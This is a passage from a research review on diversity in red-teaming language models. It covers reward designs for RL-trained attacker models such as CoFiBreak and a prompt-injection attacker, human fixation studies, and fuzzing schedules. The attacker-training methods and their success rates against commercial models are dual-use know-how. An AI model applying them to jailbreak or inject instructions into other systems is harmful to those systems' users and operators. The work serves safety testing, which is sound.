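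Lee and colleagues instead train the attacker to sample attacks in proportion to their reward. If two kinds of attack succeed 40% and 30% of the time, and each has equally many possible prompts, an attacker that samples in proportion to success would write them at a steady ratio of 57 to 43. The repeated retraining described earlier reached 95 to 5 after ten rounds. GFlowNets, which follow this principle, filled more of the grid in Wang and colleagues' tests than an attacker rewarded only for harm. However, an attacker trained this way still rarely tries attacks that almost never work, no matter how different they are.

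Li and colleagues (2025) train what they call investigator agents in rounds and penalise the strategies used in earlier rounds. A simple version of such a reward would be

$$R_t(x) = \text{success}(x) - \lambda \cdot \text{share}_{<t}(x)$$

where the last term is the share of earlier rounds' attacks that used the same strategy. If the first round ended at 95 to 5, with λ at 0.2, the more successful kind would now earn 0.40 − 0.19 = 0.21 and the other 0.30 − 0.01 = 0.29. The second round would therefore concentrate on the other kind. Each agent can still narrow, but different agents narrow to different attacks. If the second round reversed the ratio to 5 to 95, a third would turn to an untried kind of attack only if that kind succeeded more than 30% of the time.

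### A diversity reward that sometimes failed

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* shows how unpredictable such a reward can be. Its attacker, Qwen3-8B, receives a description of the goal, a specific example and a suggested way to disguise the request. The training set contained 36,220 such instructions. Unlike in Tava's studies, some of the variety therefore comes from the instructions rather than the attacker's own choices.

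Training on success improved the attacker much more on the goals it had trained on than on unfamiliar ones. The version that did best in validation succeeded 85% of the time on the trained goals, compared with 34% for the untrained model, and 29% of the time on unfamiliar goals, compared with 21%. On average, the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more diverse than those of the best trained models. Among the trained models, though, the more successful ones also wrote more diverse attacks.

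The researchers then added a reward for distance from attacks that the untrained model had written. In one comparison, the attacker trained with this reward did better on unfamiliar goals and slightly worse on familiar ones, and its successful attacks were more varied than even the untrained model's. When the researchers added the same reward to the settings that had worked best without it, training collapsed and the attacker hardly ever succeeded, even on familiar goals.

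The paper suggests that further tuning might prevent the collapse. The two rewards had equal weight, and a success earned only 0.2 in these runs, so the attacker may have gained more from writing unusual text than from succeeding. That can't be the whole explanation, because the run that went well used the same reward settings.

The reference attacks also stay fixed throughout training, so an attacker could find one new attack far from all of them and repeat it without losing reward. This did not happen in the successful run, where measured variety rose. But when the researchers read the attacks, they could not identify any new features that the diversity reward had produced.

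### Rewarding variety only among successes

Developers can apply Lehman and Stanley's minimum standard for novelty by giving the novelty bonus only to successful attacks. In the example with three options, the average reward would then be the success rate times (1 + λ × novelty). Unrelated text would get no reward whatever the weight λ, and the unfamiliar attack would get the highest reward if λ were above about 0.63.

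Song and colleagues use this principle in CoFiBreak, which trains an attacker to write conversations of several turns. A judge model scores the target's final answer on three scales from 0 to 1: how well it matches the harmful request (*a*), how far it complies (κ) and how detailed it is (δ). The score is

$$R^{\text{ida}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,(\kappa + \delta)$$

An attack can earn credit for variety only if it has the required format and this score exceeds a threshold η. The total advantage is then

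$$A = A^{\text{eff}} + 0.7\,A^{\text{strat}} + 0.21\,\bigl(A^{\text{local}} + A^{\text{global}}\bigr)$$

where the first term rewards effectiveness and the others reward three kinds of variety.

The strategy term rewards attacks that use strategies rare in their group. A judge labels the strategies in each turn, which gives the share *p_k* of each strategy *k* in the attack and its average share *p̄_k* across the group's eligible attacks. The reward is

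$$R^{\text{strat}} = -\sum_k p_k \log \bar p_k + 0.3 \sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Suppose four of five successful attacks use only strategy X and the fifth uses only Y. Each X attack gets −log 0.8, or 0.22, and the Y attack gets −log 0.2, or 1.61. The second sum, which is zero here, lowers the reward for an attack that mixes several strategies, so the attacker can't get the full bonus by putting a little of every strategy into each conversation.

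An attacker could satisfy this term and still reuse the same persona and format within each strategy. The local term therefore rewards distance from the most similar attack in the group. The global term rewards distance from the nearest entries in a memory of earlier attacks, which is similar to the archive in novelty search.

Both distance terms use embeddings from which the program has removed information about the harmful request. Otherwise, the distances would mostly reflect the subject of the request. In one of Song and colleagues' tests, attacks on the same request had an average similarity of 0.72 if they used the same strategy and 0.65 if they used different ones. Attacks that shared a strategy but sought different harms averaged 0.35.

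Song and colleagues mainly compare CoFiBreak with SEMA, an attacker trained only for success, on the same requests and against the same target, Llama 3.1 8B. They then tried both attackers' conversations on three commercial models from 2025 and early 2026. They counted strategies using a separate list of 397 entries not used in training. They compared equal numbers of successful attacks, because an attacker with more successes would probably show more strategies even if it were no more varied. CoFiBreak found 1.9 times as many strategies as SEMA on GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times as many on Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times as many on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

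More variety generally did not come with a lower success rate. On one set of requests, CoFiBreak succeeded within ten attempts for 71% of requests to Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 24% for SEMA and 36% for the next-best method. But on GPT-5-mini with the same requests, CoFiBreak succeeded on 20% and SEMA on 27%.

Song and colleagues also removed parts of the reward one at a time:

| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Requests with a success in five attempts | Diversity |
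|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 66.7% | 93.3% | 0.259 |
| No strategy term | 57.3% | 90.0% | 0.235 |
| No distance terms | 60.0% | 93.3% | 0.177 |
| Request left in the embeddings | 70.7% | 100% | 0.220 |
| Success threshold set to zero | 41.3% | 86.7% | 0.321 |

Setting the threshold to zero produced the most diverse attacks and the lowest success rate, as the simple example would suggest. Each version wrote only 150 attacks, on 30 requests, so differences in success of less than about ten percentage points may be due to chance. Raising the diversity weights to roughly twice their usual values also reduced the share of requests with at least one success in five attempts, to 73%.

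The remaining weakness is that Song and colleagues fix the list of strategies before training, so, as they acknowledge, it can't include new strategies as they emerge. The attacker may still use a new strategy, and the distance terms may reward it, but the strategy term can't count it as new.

### Training against many defenders

Another approach changes the opponents instead of the reward. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained mainly to find prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads. The attacker started from GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models, so it is far larger than the attackers in the other studies.

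The attacker earns a reward when a valid attack succeeds, and the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and completing their original task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and the attacker has to find others. Wallace and colleagues report that during a large run, the attacker's success against one defender repeatedly fell as the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. In Tava's runs, training the defender only delayed narrowing, but those defenders received far less training.

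In preliminary experiments with a single defender, Wallace and colleagues observed that the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Collapse was more likely when the attacker trained without a learning defender, which fits Tava's result with the frozen defender. They give no measurements for either observation. To counter the collapse, they trained the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses, so that no single attack would work on all of them.

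In an early run, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks often worked less well on the other defenders. This is evidence that the attacker adapted to its opponent, since a single universal attack would have worked on all nine.

However, the test doesn't measure variety against any one defender. An attacker that had learned only nine attacks, one for each defender, could produce the same result while using the same attack every time it faced a given defender. The paper lists diverse attacks on the same goal among its aims, and reports that the finished GPT-Red showed strong diversity even within a single training environment. This finding rests on the researchers' own reading of the attacks. They report no equivalent of ADR and no count of distinct strategies.

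## Studies of people: fixation on known failure types

People also tend to repeat what has worked for them. In one form of this, called the *Einstellung* effect after a German word for a mental set, a familiar solution comes to mind first and keeps people from noticing a better one.

To demonstrate fixation, researchers have to show that people miss something they would have found without knowing the familiar solution. They need to compare these people with others who never learned that solution, or test the same people when it is absent. Repetition alone doesn't prove fixation, because people may have good reasons to reuse a method that works.

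### Practice with one method

In 1942, Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out a set amount of water using three unmarked jars. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) gives the example of jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, with a target of 100. The solution is to fill the 127-unit jar, then pour from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100).

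After several problems solved by the same long method, Luchins gave people one that also had a shortcut. For example, jars of 23, 49 and 3 units can produce 20 units by the long method (49 − 23 − 3 − 3) or by the shortcut (23 − 3). Most people kept using the long method. He then gave them a problem that only the shortcut solves, such as getting 25 units from jars of 28, 76 and 3. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, reports that many people said this problem could not be solved, although a comparison group that saw only this problem solved it quickly. Only this last result is clear evidence of fixation, because the long method also solves the earlier problem.

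Luchins also claimed that the amount of practice beyond one problem made no difference. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, tested this with 81 students, who solved between 0 and 40 practice problems:

| Practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the shortcut on both problems that allowed either method | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
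| Solved the problem that needed the shortcut | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Used the shortcut on both of two later problems | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

Students formed the habit quickly (first row), but it seldom kept them from finding the shortcut when they needed it until they had practised a lot (second row). After ten practice problems, nobody used the shortcut on both problems that allowed it, yet everyone found it when the long method stopped working. After 40 practice problems, more than half failed to find it even then. The groups were small, with 9 to 21 students each judging by the percentages, but the overall decline in the share who found the shortcut was large and statistically clear.

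The last row suggests a partial remedy. After students faced a problem that the long method could not solve, many switched to the shortcut even where the long method would have worked. The effect was weaker for the students who had practised most. A red-teamer might similarly start looking for other attacks once the developers block the usual one.

The effect also occurs in word puzzles. In *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving*, Ellis and Reingold (2014) gave people six letters, one of them a distractor, and asked for a five-letter word. People did worse when the three central letters spelled a familiar word than when the same letters were in a meaningless order.

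### Chess players and the familiar mate

Experts can fall into this trap too. In studies from 2008, Bilalić and colleagues asked strong chess players to find the shortest win in a position with two winning sequences. One was a well-known five-move sequence, the smothered mate, and the other was a less familiar mate in three moves. All the players quickly saw the smothered mate and then said they were looking for something shorter. Those who failed to find the shorter mate saw the position again with one piece moved, so that the smothered mate no longer worked.

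| Players | Found the shorter win when the familiar one was available | Found it when the familiar one was blocked |
|---|---|---|
| International Masters | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average players) | not tested | 0% |

International Masters did about as well when the position included the familiar win as Class A players did when it didn't. The two groups are three standard deviations apart in skill, a gap at which the weaker player almost never wins a game. Bilalić and colleagues report similar differences for other positions and when they asked players for the best solution instead of the shortest.

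In a second study, they tracked the eyes of new groups of Candidate Masters and showed each group only one version of the position. Everyone who saw the blocked version found the shorter win, and nobody who saw the original did. The players who failed believed they were searching for alternatives, but their eyes kept returning to the squares of the smothered mate. A red-teamer who reports trying many other approaches could be mistaken in the same way.

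The familiar win continued to influence players for a time after it was blocked. Players who had already seen the original position took 78 seconds on average to solve the blocked version, compared with 37 seconds for equally skilled players who hadn't seen the original.

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, varied how good the familiar move was. When it was good but not the best, the players who chose it kept looking at it throughout, while some experts gradually looked away from it and found the best move. When it was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it. So people get stuck on a familiar idea mainly when it works reasonably well, as an attack that still succeeds does.

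### Missing the second abnormality

In the 1960s, radiologists noticed that finding one abnormality in an image seemed to make them miss others. They called this *satisfaction of search*. The review *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that such misses account for up to a third of certain reading errors.

Many laboratory studies have overstated the effect. They took images with an easy and a hard target, kept only those in which the searcher found the easy one first, and compared the detection rate for the hard target in those images with its rate when it appeared alone. This selection discards the images in which the hard target happened to be easy enough to find first.

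Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, show how large the distortion can be. Suppose searchers find the hard target 65% of the time and the easy one 90% of the time, and finding one has no effect on finding the other. They will find both in 58.5% of images. If they find the easy one first in four fifths of these, that makes 46.8%, and they find only the easy one in another 31.5%. The usual calculation then gives

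$$\frac{46.8}{46.8 + 31.5} \approx 60\%$$

which looks like a five-point drop from 65%, even though there is no effect.

Becker and colleagues applied a correction to two of their own experiments, in which 59 students searched for letters, and the apparent effect vanished. In a third data set, from other researchers, the effect remained but shrank from 1.63 to 0.95 standard deviations.

The effect also persists after correction in a recent experiment with more complex images. In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and asked people to find them all, with an average of 30 seconds per scene. Each scene had versions with an obvious face, a faint one or both, and nobody saw the same scene twice.

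| Detection of faint faces | 60 lay people | 18 radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Faint face alone in the scene | 58.3% | 68.5% |
| Obvious face also in the scene | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Expected rate after finding the obvious face, if that had no effect | 55.4% | 66.3% |
| Actual rate after finding the obvious face | 46.2% | 47.4% |

After the correction, finding the obvious face lowered lay people's performance by about nine percentage points and radiologists' by about 19. The figure for radiologists is less certain because Hollingworth and colleagues had calculated that they needed 40 participants but could recruit only 18 radiologists.

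### Which explanation survives

The original explanation was that people stop searching too soon. Early tests seemed to rule this out, since radiologists spent as long on images with two abnormalities as on images with one. But radiologists can shift their attention within an image without changing the total time they spend on it. In a later study of chest scans, readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained an added nodule and 12 seconds less on the rest.

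In the forest scenes, lay people who had found only the obvious face gave up after 12.8 seconds, compared with 16.5 seconds when they had missed a faint face that was alone in the scene. People who stopped sooner after a find also tended to show a larger effect, but the correlation was modest (−0.32), so differences in stopping time account for only about a tenth of the variation in the effect between people.

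The experiment also gave people some reason to stop early. A faint face appeared in one third of the scenes with an obvious face, but in half of the scenes without one. Participants weren't told these proportions, but someone who roughly sensed them could reasonably have spent less time searching after finding an obvious face. In that case, stopping early was a decision about how to use limited time, not necessarily a failure to see.

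Another explanation is that finding one target tunes people to look for more of the same. This is the closest parallel to a greedy search. The best evidence comes from simulated baggage checks with nearly 100 possible targets. According to Adamo and colleagues, people missed the second target less often if it shared the first one's colour or category, and least often if the two were identical. They still missed some identical targets, so tuning can't be the whole explanation.

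The remaining explanation is that the first find uses up attention and memory. People miss fewer second targets when the program removes the first target from the display after they find it. They miss more when clutter surrounds the second target, although the same clutter doesn't increase misses when there is only one target.

All three explanations have some support, but researchers disagree about how much each contributes. Adamo and colleagues proposed a theory that gives early stopping no significant role, while Hollingworth and colleagues consider it a substantial cause, at least when images are complex and time is limited.

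Radiologists often miss abnormalities they have looked at. In one study of chest images, they had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed, whereas people searching simple letter displays have looked at around half of the second targets they miss. The chatbot reviewer could similarly open a conversation that encourages extreme fasting, check it for dose errors and mark it as safe. Her records would then list that region as covered.

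These studies are an imperfect model of missed clusters. *How did I miss that?* points out that the missed second target is typically of the same type as the first, for instance two fractures in one image. A missed failure type is more like what radiologists call an incidental finding, such as a cancer in an image that the reader was checking for pneumonia. The reader can miss it without having found anything first, perhaps simply because they were looking for something else.

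### Lawyers who thought they had finished

The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study were also satisfied too early. They wanted three quarters of the relevant documents but had found only about a fifth. A poor search system is unlikely to be the main reason. Salton (1986) thought better weighting of words might have improved the results, but considered the system state of the art and typical of automatic text search at the time.

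The study is strong evidence of false confidence but only weak evidence of fixation. The lawyers' mistake resembles stopping early after a find, but the study didn't compare them with lawyers who had seen fewer relevant documents, or a smaller share of them, so it can't show that their finds caused the mistake. They may have stopped because the results looked good, because they couldn't think of other search words, or because they couldn't tell from the results how much was missing.

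### Repetition among human red-teamers

Records of red-teaming raise the same problem of interpretation. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to provoke harmful answers from language models, and released 38,961 attacks. Some workers used templates, such as asking for an insulting term that starts with a given letter and refers to a given group. With 20 groups and 26 letters, this one template would yield 520 attacks.

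Ganguli and colleagues attribute this pattern to the workers' incentives, though it resembles the output of a greedy search. Workers could earn more by completing more tasks in the same time, and templates saved them from thinking about each attack. A worker might have known ten other approaches and used none. Paying only for new kinds of failure would weaken this incentive, as bug bounties try to do by rejecting repeated reports.

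The subjects of the attacks were also uneven. Labels on about 3% of the data, or roughly 1,200 attacks, show that the five most common subjects were:

- discrimination and injustice
- hate speech and offensive language
- violence and incitement
- non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating
- bullying and harassment

Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation, terrorism and animal abuse were less common. This is evidence of uneven coverage but not of fixation, because nobody knows what the same workers would have tried without their early successes. They may have begun with subjects that came easily to mind, avoided ones that were upsetting to write about, or followed what they took the instructions to mean.

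Non-violent unethical behaviour ranked only fourth among the five common subjects, even though attacks on that subject succeeded relatively often. This suggests that workers did not simply follow success. But the labels describe the whole crowd, so individual workers may still have repeated whatever first worked for them.

The subject labels also don't show whether two attacks exploit the same weakness. An insult template applied to 20 groups counts as many attacks on one subject, and a single trick that works for both bullying and terrorism counts under two subjects.

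If 100 workers each repeat a single favourite attack, their combined data can still contain up to 100 kinds of attack, because the favourites may differ. This may partly explain why the 2024 survey *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* found that attacks written by people were diverse, while attacks generated by models were heavily clustered. The survey concluded that human annotators remained a crucial part of red-teaming. It predates attackers such as CoFiBreak, whose training rewards variety, so the contrast may be smaller now.

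### Removing what people have already found

Hiding earlier finds has the best experimental support. In letter displays, people missed fewer second targets when the program removed the first target after they found it. When the program instead ended the search after the first find and later showed the same display without that target, people found the remaining target as often as when it had been the only one from the start. All the chess players who had missed the shorter win found it once the familiar win was no longer available.

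The equivalent for the chatbot reviewer would be to filter out conversations that resemble known dose errors, or to give the remaining ones to a colleague who hasn't seen those errors. This works only if the filter is accurate. A filter that removed every conversation about children's medicines might also remove one about a child who stopped taking a prescribed drug. Red-teamers can also attack a version of the model that already resists the known attack, much like Luchins's last problem, which the long method couldn't solve.

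A new colleague's lack of practice could also help. In Crooks and McNeil's experiment, 95% of students with no practice solved the problem that needed the shortcut, compared with 43% of those with the most practice. A team that briefs every new member on its best attacks loses some of this advantage. But a new member who hasn't been briefed may waste time rediscovering those attacks, so a team might let people work alone for a while before they compare notes.

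Adding people helps less if they all share habits. If each International Master has a 50% chance of finding the shorter win, the chance that at least one of three working separately finds it is 87.5%. For Candidate Masters, whose success rate was zero, the same calculation gives zero for a team of any size. The calculation assumes that the players' chances are independent, which may not be true if they learned from similar books. Varied training or background is valuable if it leads people to think of different attacks first.

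### Instructions, checklists and assigned areas

Telling people to expect more targets may keep them searching, but it's unclear whether they find more. Adamo and colleagues describe a study in which people who expected a second target searched longer after finding the first. In *Great expectations*, groups given different initial instructions found both targets at similar rates, in 56% and 53% of two-target displays. The usual measure of missed second targets still differed between the groups, probably because it also depends on how well people find single targets. A team testing new instructions should therefore count how often people find each type of target, as well as comparing detection before and after a first find.

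Another proposal is to have people search systematically, for example from left to right across an image. Assigning each red-teamer a topic or type of user applies the same idea to a larger search. Adamo and colleagues report that checklists can help people look for single targets, but doubt that they help with images that contain several targets. In one study, radiologists who described their search aloud missed fewer second abnormalities, perhaps because they searched more deliberately.

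Assigning areas to people addresses uneven coverage by ensuring that somebody looks in each one, but that person may still miss an unfamiliar failure or try only one attack. As with the cells of a grid, ten assigned topics may all yield the same weakness. Some time also needs to remain unassigned, because nobody can assign a topic that is missing from the list.

### When suggestions narrow the search

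Suggestions can restrict what a stuck red-teamer thinks of, because even correct examples can make other answers harder to think of. In a 1968 experiment that Bilalić and colleagues cite, people who saw the names of some American states and then tried to recall as many as possible came up with fewer than people who saw none.

Designers show a similar tendency, known as *design fixation*. Jansson and Smith drew attention to it in 1991 with a study of engineers who copied features of an example they had seen, including its flaws. In *Methodological diversity and theoretical integration* (2019), Crilly describes three decades of research on the subject and asks in the subtitle whether the field has itself become fixated on particular research methods.

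Tools that point to likely targets have also had mixed results. In one study, contrast dye, which makes possible abnormalities stand out in a medical image, increased the number of missed second abnormalities. The researchers suspected that the dye drew attention away from low-contrast areas. In another study, software that marked suspicious areas made no difference, although Adamo and colleagues note that later work may contradict this.

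None of these experiments used suggestions from a language model, but they point to two risks. A model that suggests attacks similar to the last success would strengthen the red-teamer's habit of repeating what worked. Even varied suggestions could make a team's attacks less diverse if everyone receives the same list, because that diversity comes from differences between people. It may be safer to ask red-teamers for their own ideas first, then give each person different suggestions.

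### How far the puzzles carry over

The water-jar and chess experiments measure fixation well because each has a known alternative solution that people can find when they aren't fixated. Red-teaming seldom has one, so a red-teamer who repeats one attack may be fixated or may have judged correctly that another attack isn't worth the time. The experiments also last minutes, while red-teamers may work for weeks, take breaks and talk to one another. Longer work could weaken fixation by giving people time to forget the first idea, or strengthen it through practice, as the students' results would suggest.

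The most relevant similarity is that a known attack usually still works, and Sheridan and Reingold found that even experts kept to a familiar move when it still worked. The most important difference is the goal. The chess players had one shorter win to find and knew they should look for it. A red-teamer whose pay or reputation depends on the number of successful attacks may have no reason to look for a different attack.

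A direct test could adapt Crooks and McNeil's design. Researchers would give a model two known weaknesses, then randomly assign red-teamers to practise on the first weakness 0, 10 or 40 times. They would then ask everyone to find as many different weaknesses as possible, with the same time and pay. If those with more practice found the second weakness less often, that would be fixation. Blocking the first weakness for half of each group would show whether people recover once it stops working.

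The number of people needed would depend on the size of the effect. If practice cut success from 95% to 43%, as with the water jars, 15 to 20 people per group would usually be enough to detect it. If the drop were only from 58% to 48%, as among the lay people searching forest scenes, the researchers would need nearly 400 per group.

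## Records of software fuzzing and bug hunting

Security testers look for failures in ordinary software much as red-teamers do in AI models. In *fuzzing*, a tool automatically runs a program on many generated inputs, often malformed, until the program crashes. The practice dates from the early 1990s, so it offers a long record of real searches.

### One cycle of AFL

A purely random fuzzer learns nothing from an input that doesn't crash the program. According to the survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), the most influential improvement came with American Fuzzy Lop, or AFL, which also records which code each input runs. Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2016), in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, describe its cycle:

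1. Take the next input from a queue of stored inputs, called seeds.
2. Decide how many altered copies of it to make. This number is the seed's *energy*.
3. Make each copy by flipping bits, putting in extreme values, or deleting and inserting blocks.
4. Run the program on the copy, and record each step from one block of code to another and how often it occurs.
5. If the program crashes, save the copy as a find. If it doesn't crash but takes a step that no seed has taken, add the copy to the queue. Discard most of the rest.
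6. Go on to the next seed, and start again at the front after the last one.

AFL also keeps a copy that repeats a known step a clearly different number of times, such as twice instead of once. A change from 101 times to 102 is too small to count.

As in novelty search, a coverage-guided fuzzer keeps inputs that trigger new behaviour, even if they don't crash the program. Böhme and colleagues show the benefit with a tiny program that crashes only on the input "bad!". The program checks one character at a time and stops at the first wrong one. With 256 possible characters in each position, random guessing would take about 4.3 billion inputs on average. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the first input that starts with "b", then one that starts with "ba", then one that starts with "bad", all of which would be discarded by a fuzzer that kept only crashing inputs. If each mutation replaces one character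 at random, it has a 1/4 chance of picking the right position and a 1/256 chance of picking the right character. Each of the four steps therefore takes 1,024 mutations on average, or about 4,100 in all.

### Why the inputs still pile up

AFL gives a seed about the same energy every time its turn comes, yet most of the inputs it generates run the same few paths through the program. Böhme and colleagues explain this with a *Markov chain*, a model of movement between states in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each state is a path, and *p_ij* is the chance that mutating the seed for path *i* produces an input that takes path *j*. If a walker moved through the paths according to these chances, the share of time it spent on path *j* would settle at

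$$\pi_j = \sum_i \pi_i\, p_{ij}$$

In practice, a few paths have very high shares and a great many have very low ones. Mutation usually damages an input. For example, a mutation of the seed "bad?" has nearly a 1/4 chance of changing the first letter but only a 1/1,024 chance of causing the crash.

Suppose the fuzzer starts from "ball" and makes 512 mutations of each seed in turn. By their calculation, it finds the first word that starts with "bad" in the fourth turn, but spends five of the next seven turns on other seeds and reaches the crash in the 11th. By then, 45% of its inputs don't start with "b", and only 5% start with "bad".

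They measured the same pattern in nm, a tool for examining compiled programs. After ten minutes of fuzzing, 30% of the known paths had each been run by a single input, while 10% had each been run by 1,000 to 100,000 inputs. The busiest paths are often those that reject an invalid file.

AFL's inputs concentrate because random changes to an input tend to lead to the same place in the program, not because the search returns to its hits, as a greedy search does. New attempts may therefore be unevenly spread even when every known kind of find gets an equal turn, as cells do in MAP-Elites. For example, if a red-teamer rewrites prompts at random, most of the rewrites could end in the same polite refusal.

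### Moving effort to rare paths

AFLFast, the version that Böhme and colleagues built, sets the energy of the seed for path *i* at

$$p(i) = \min\left(\frac{\alpha(i)}{\beta}\cdot\frac{2^{s(i)}}{f(i)},\; M\right)$$

Here α(*i*) is AFL's own rating of the seed, β is a constant above 1, *s*(*i*) is how many times the fuzzer has chosen the seed, *f*(*i*) is how many inputs have taken its path, and *M* is an upper limit. A new seed gets little energy at first. If its path stays rare, its energy grows quickly each time the fuzzer chooses it.

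With α/β at 1,000, a seed that the fuzzer has chosen five times gets 3,200 mutations if 10 inputs have taken its path, but only about three if 10,000 have. AFLFast also reorders the queue so that the seeds chosen least often go first, with ties going to the seed with the rarest path.

In eight 24-hour runs on nm, each starting from an empty file, AFLFast found nine previously unreported vulnerabilities and three lesser bugs. AFL found six of those vulnerabilities and two of the bugs. AFLFast found the six about seven times as fast on average. The largest gain cut the time to find a vulnerability from 12.2 hours to 52 minutes, and the smallest cut it from 10.7 hours to 2.8 hours.

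AFLFast also produced more than ten times as many "unique" crashes, but this figure is less informative because AFL counts a crash as unique if it takes a new path, so one bug can produce many of them. Böhme and colleagues manually examined more than 1,200 unique crashes of nm, and their bug list for nm has only 12 entries.

Moving effort to rare paths can also make a fuzzer miss bugs. On 150 benchmark programs from a hacking contest, collaborators found that AFLFast exposed errors 19 times as fast as AFL on average and found seven that AFL missed. In one run, though, AFL found four that AFLFast missed. Böhme and colleagues argue that both versions would eventually find the same bugs because they mutate inputs in the same way, but a search with limited time can still miss some.

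*A Feature-Oriented Corpus for Understanding, Evaluating and Improving Fuzz Testing* (2019) describes a test program on which AFLFast found no new paths after 6,360 seconds, while AFL kept finding them until it reached a crash. AFLFast's formula caused the problem because when *f*(*i*) becomes very large, the energy becomes very small, and the fuzzer moves quickly through its queue, doing almost nothing with each seed. Setting a minimum energy let a modified version find a bug that AFLFast had missed.

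Later comparisons also cast doubt on how general the gain is. In *PrescientFuzz* (2024), choosing seeds at random covered more code than the AFLFast-based schedule that the fuzzing library LibAFL used by default. The researchers had first compared their own method only with that default, which made its advantage look larger than it was. This result concerns coverage and one reimplementation, so it doesn't overturn the findings on nm, but it shows why a method for spreading a search should have to beat random choice as well as the method it replaces.

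### Seeds that still have something to reveal

Another approach is to favour seeds whose mutations keep producing varied behaviour. Böhme, Manès and Cha, in *Boosting Fuzzer Efficiency* (2023, first published in 2020), present a schedule called Entropic, which scores a seed by its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where *p_i* is the share of the seed's mutations that show behaviour *i*. If 99% of a seed's mutations do one thing and 1% do another, its entropy is 0.06. If they divide equally among four behaviours, it is 1.39, and the fuzzer chooses that seed more often. (The formula has to be adjusted when one input shows several behaviours at once.)

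In the first version, the fuzzer would never have chosen a seed it had not already tried, because a seed with no recorded behaviours had an estimated entropy of zero. The red-teamer who tried each family of attacks once could abandon role-play for the same reason. Trying every new seed a fixed number of times wasted too much effort, so Böhme, Manès and Cha instead added one to the count of every known behaviour. An untried seed then starts with a high score and loses it only if its mutations are repetitive.

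They also had to leave out behaviours that almost every input shows, because these made the scores of different seeds nearly identical. A red team measuring the variety of a chatbot's answers might similarly want to leave out its standard refusals.

In six-hour runs on 263 open-source programs, Entropic covered more code than the standard schedule of LibFuzzer, Google's fuzzer, in about 77% of cases. For half the programs, it reached LibFuzzer's six-hour coverage at least twice as fast. The two were level after ten minutes, and Entropic's lead grew from there. This makes sense, because nearly any seed leads to something new at the start. Entropic became LibFuzzer's default after an independent evaluation at Google. Few other remedies for repetition have been used routinely on that scale.

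However, entropy measures how varied the behaviours reached by a seed's mutations are, so a seed whose mutations keep reaching ten rare but already known behaviours would score well without finding anything new.

AFLFast and Entropic do not give a seed extra energy for having caused crashes. Böhme and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method that did, and therefore favoured more crashing inputs for known errors. Training an attacker model only on its success rate rewards repeating known attacks in much the same way.

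### The price of the next bug

More computing power is an obvious answer to a search that has stopped finding things. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, argue that it mostly buys rediscovery. They used over four years of processor time on almost 300 programs, and proposed two rules:

- To find the same bugs in half the time, a tester needs twice as many machines.
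- To find a fixed number of additional bugs in the same time, a tester has to multiply the number of machines. Each new bug might require doubling it.

In a set of 25 programs with one known vulnerability each, 512 machines would find in under a minute the vulnerabilities that one machine found in five hours and 40 minutes. New code was much harder to reach. In one program, Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

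The reason is that some bugs are far rarer than others. If a random input has a chance *p_i* of triggering bug *i*, the expected number of different bugs after *n* inputs is

$$S(n) = \sum_i \left[1 - (1-p_i)^n\right]$$

Suppose the chances that an input triggers each bug are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on without end. A tester then finds about 10 bugs with a thousand inputs, about 20 with a million and about 30 with a billion. With a thousand times as many machines, the tester could find the first 10 in a thousandth of the time, or find 10 more in the same time. This pattern doesn't hold if all the bugs are equally easy to find, or if only one is left.

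Böhme and Falk simulated these machine counts. They ran ordinary fuzzing campaigns and divided the times by the number of simulated machines, so the fall from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute was calculated, not measured. The slow growth in new bugs is better evidence because it reflects how discoveries actually slowed during the campaigns. Real machines would do worse than the simulation, which assumes that every machine can use every new seed immediately.

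Sharing seeds made a large difference. In a preliminary test, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that did not share seeds scaled hardly better than 32 with no guidance. The advice to let red-teamers work alone before comparing notes can still hold, because a fuzzer's seed is usually a step towards unexplored code, while a colleague's best attack is a finished solution that people tend to copy. A red team might therefore do well to share near misses early and wait before sharing successful attacks.

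The rules also depend on the search method staying the same. Several practitioners who responded to the paper made this point, and one said that better mutations and feedback could cut the computing needed by orders of magnitude. In the "bad!" program, keeping partial matches reduced the work about a million-fold, a gain that no realistic purchase of machines could have matched.

### Bug hunting in the field

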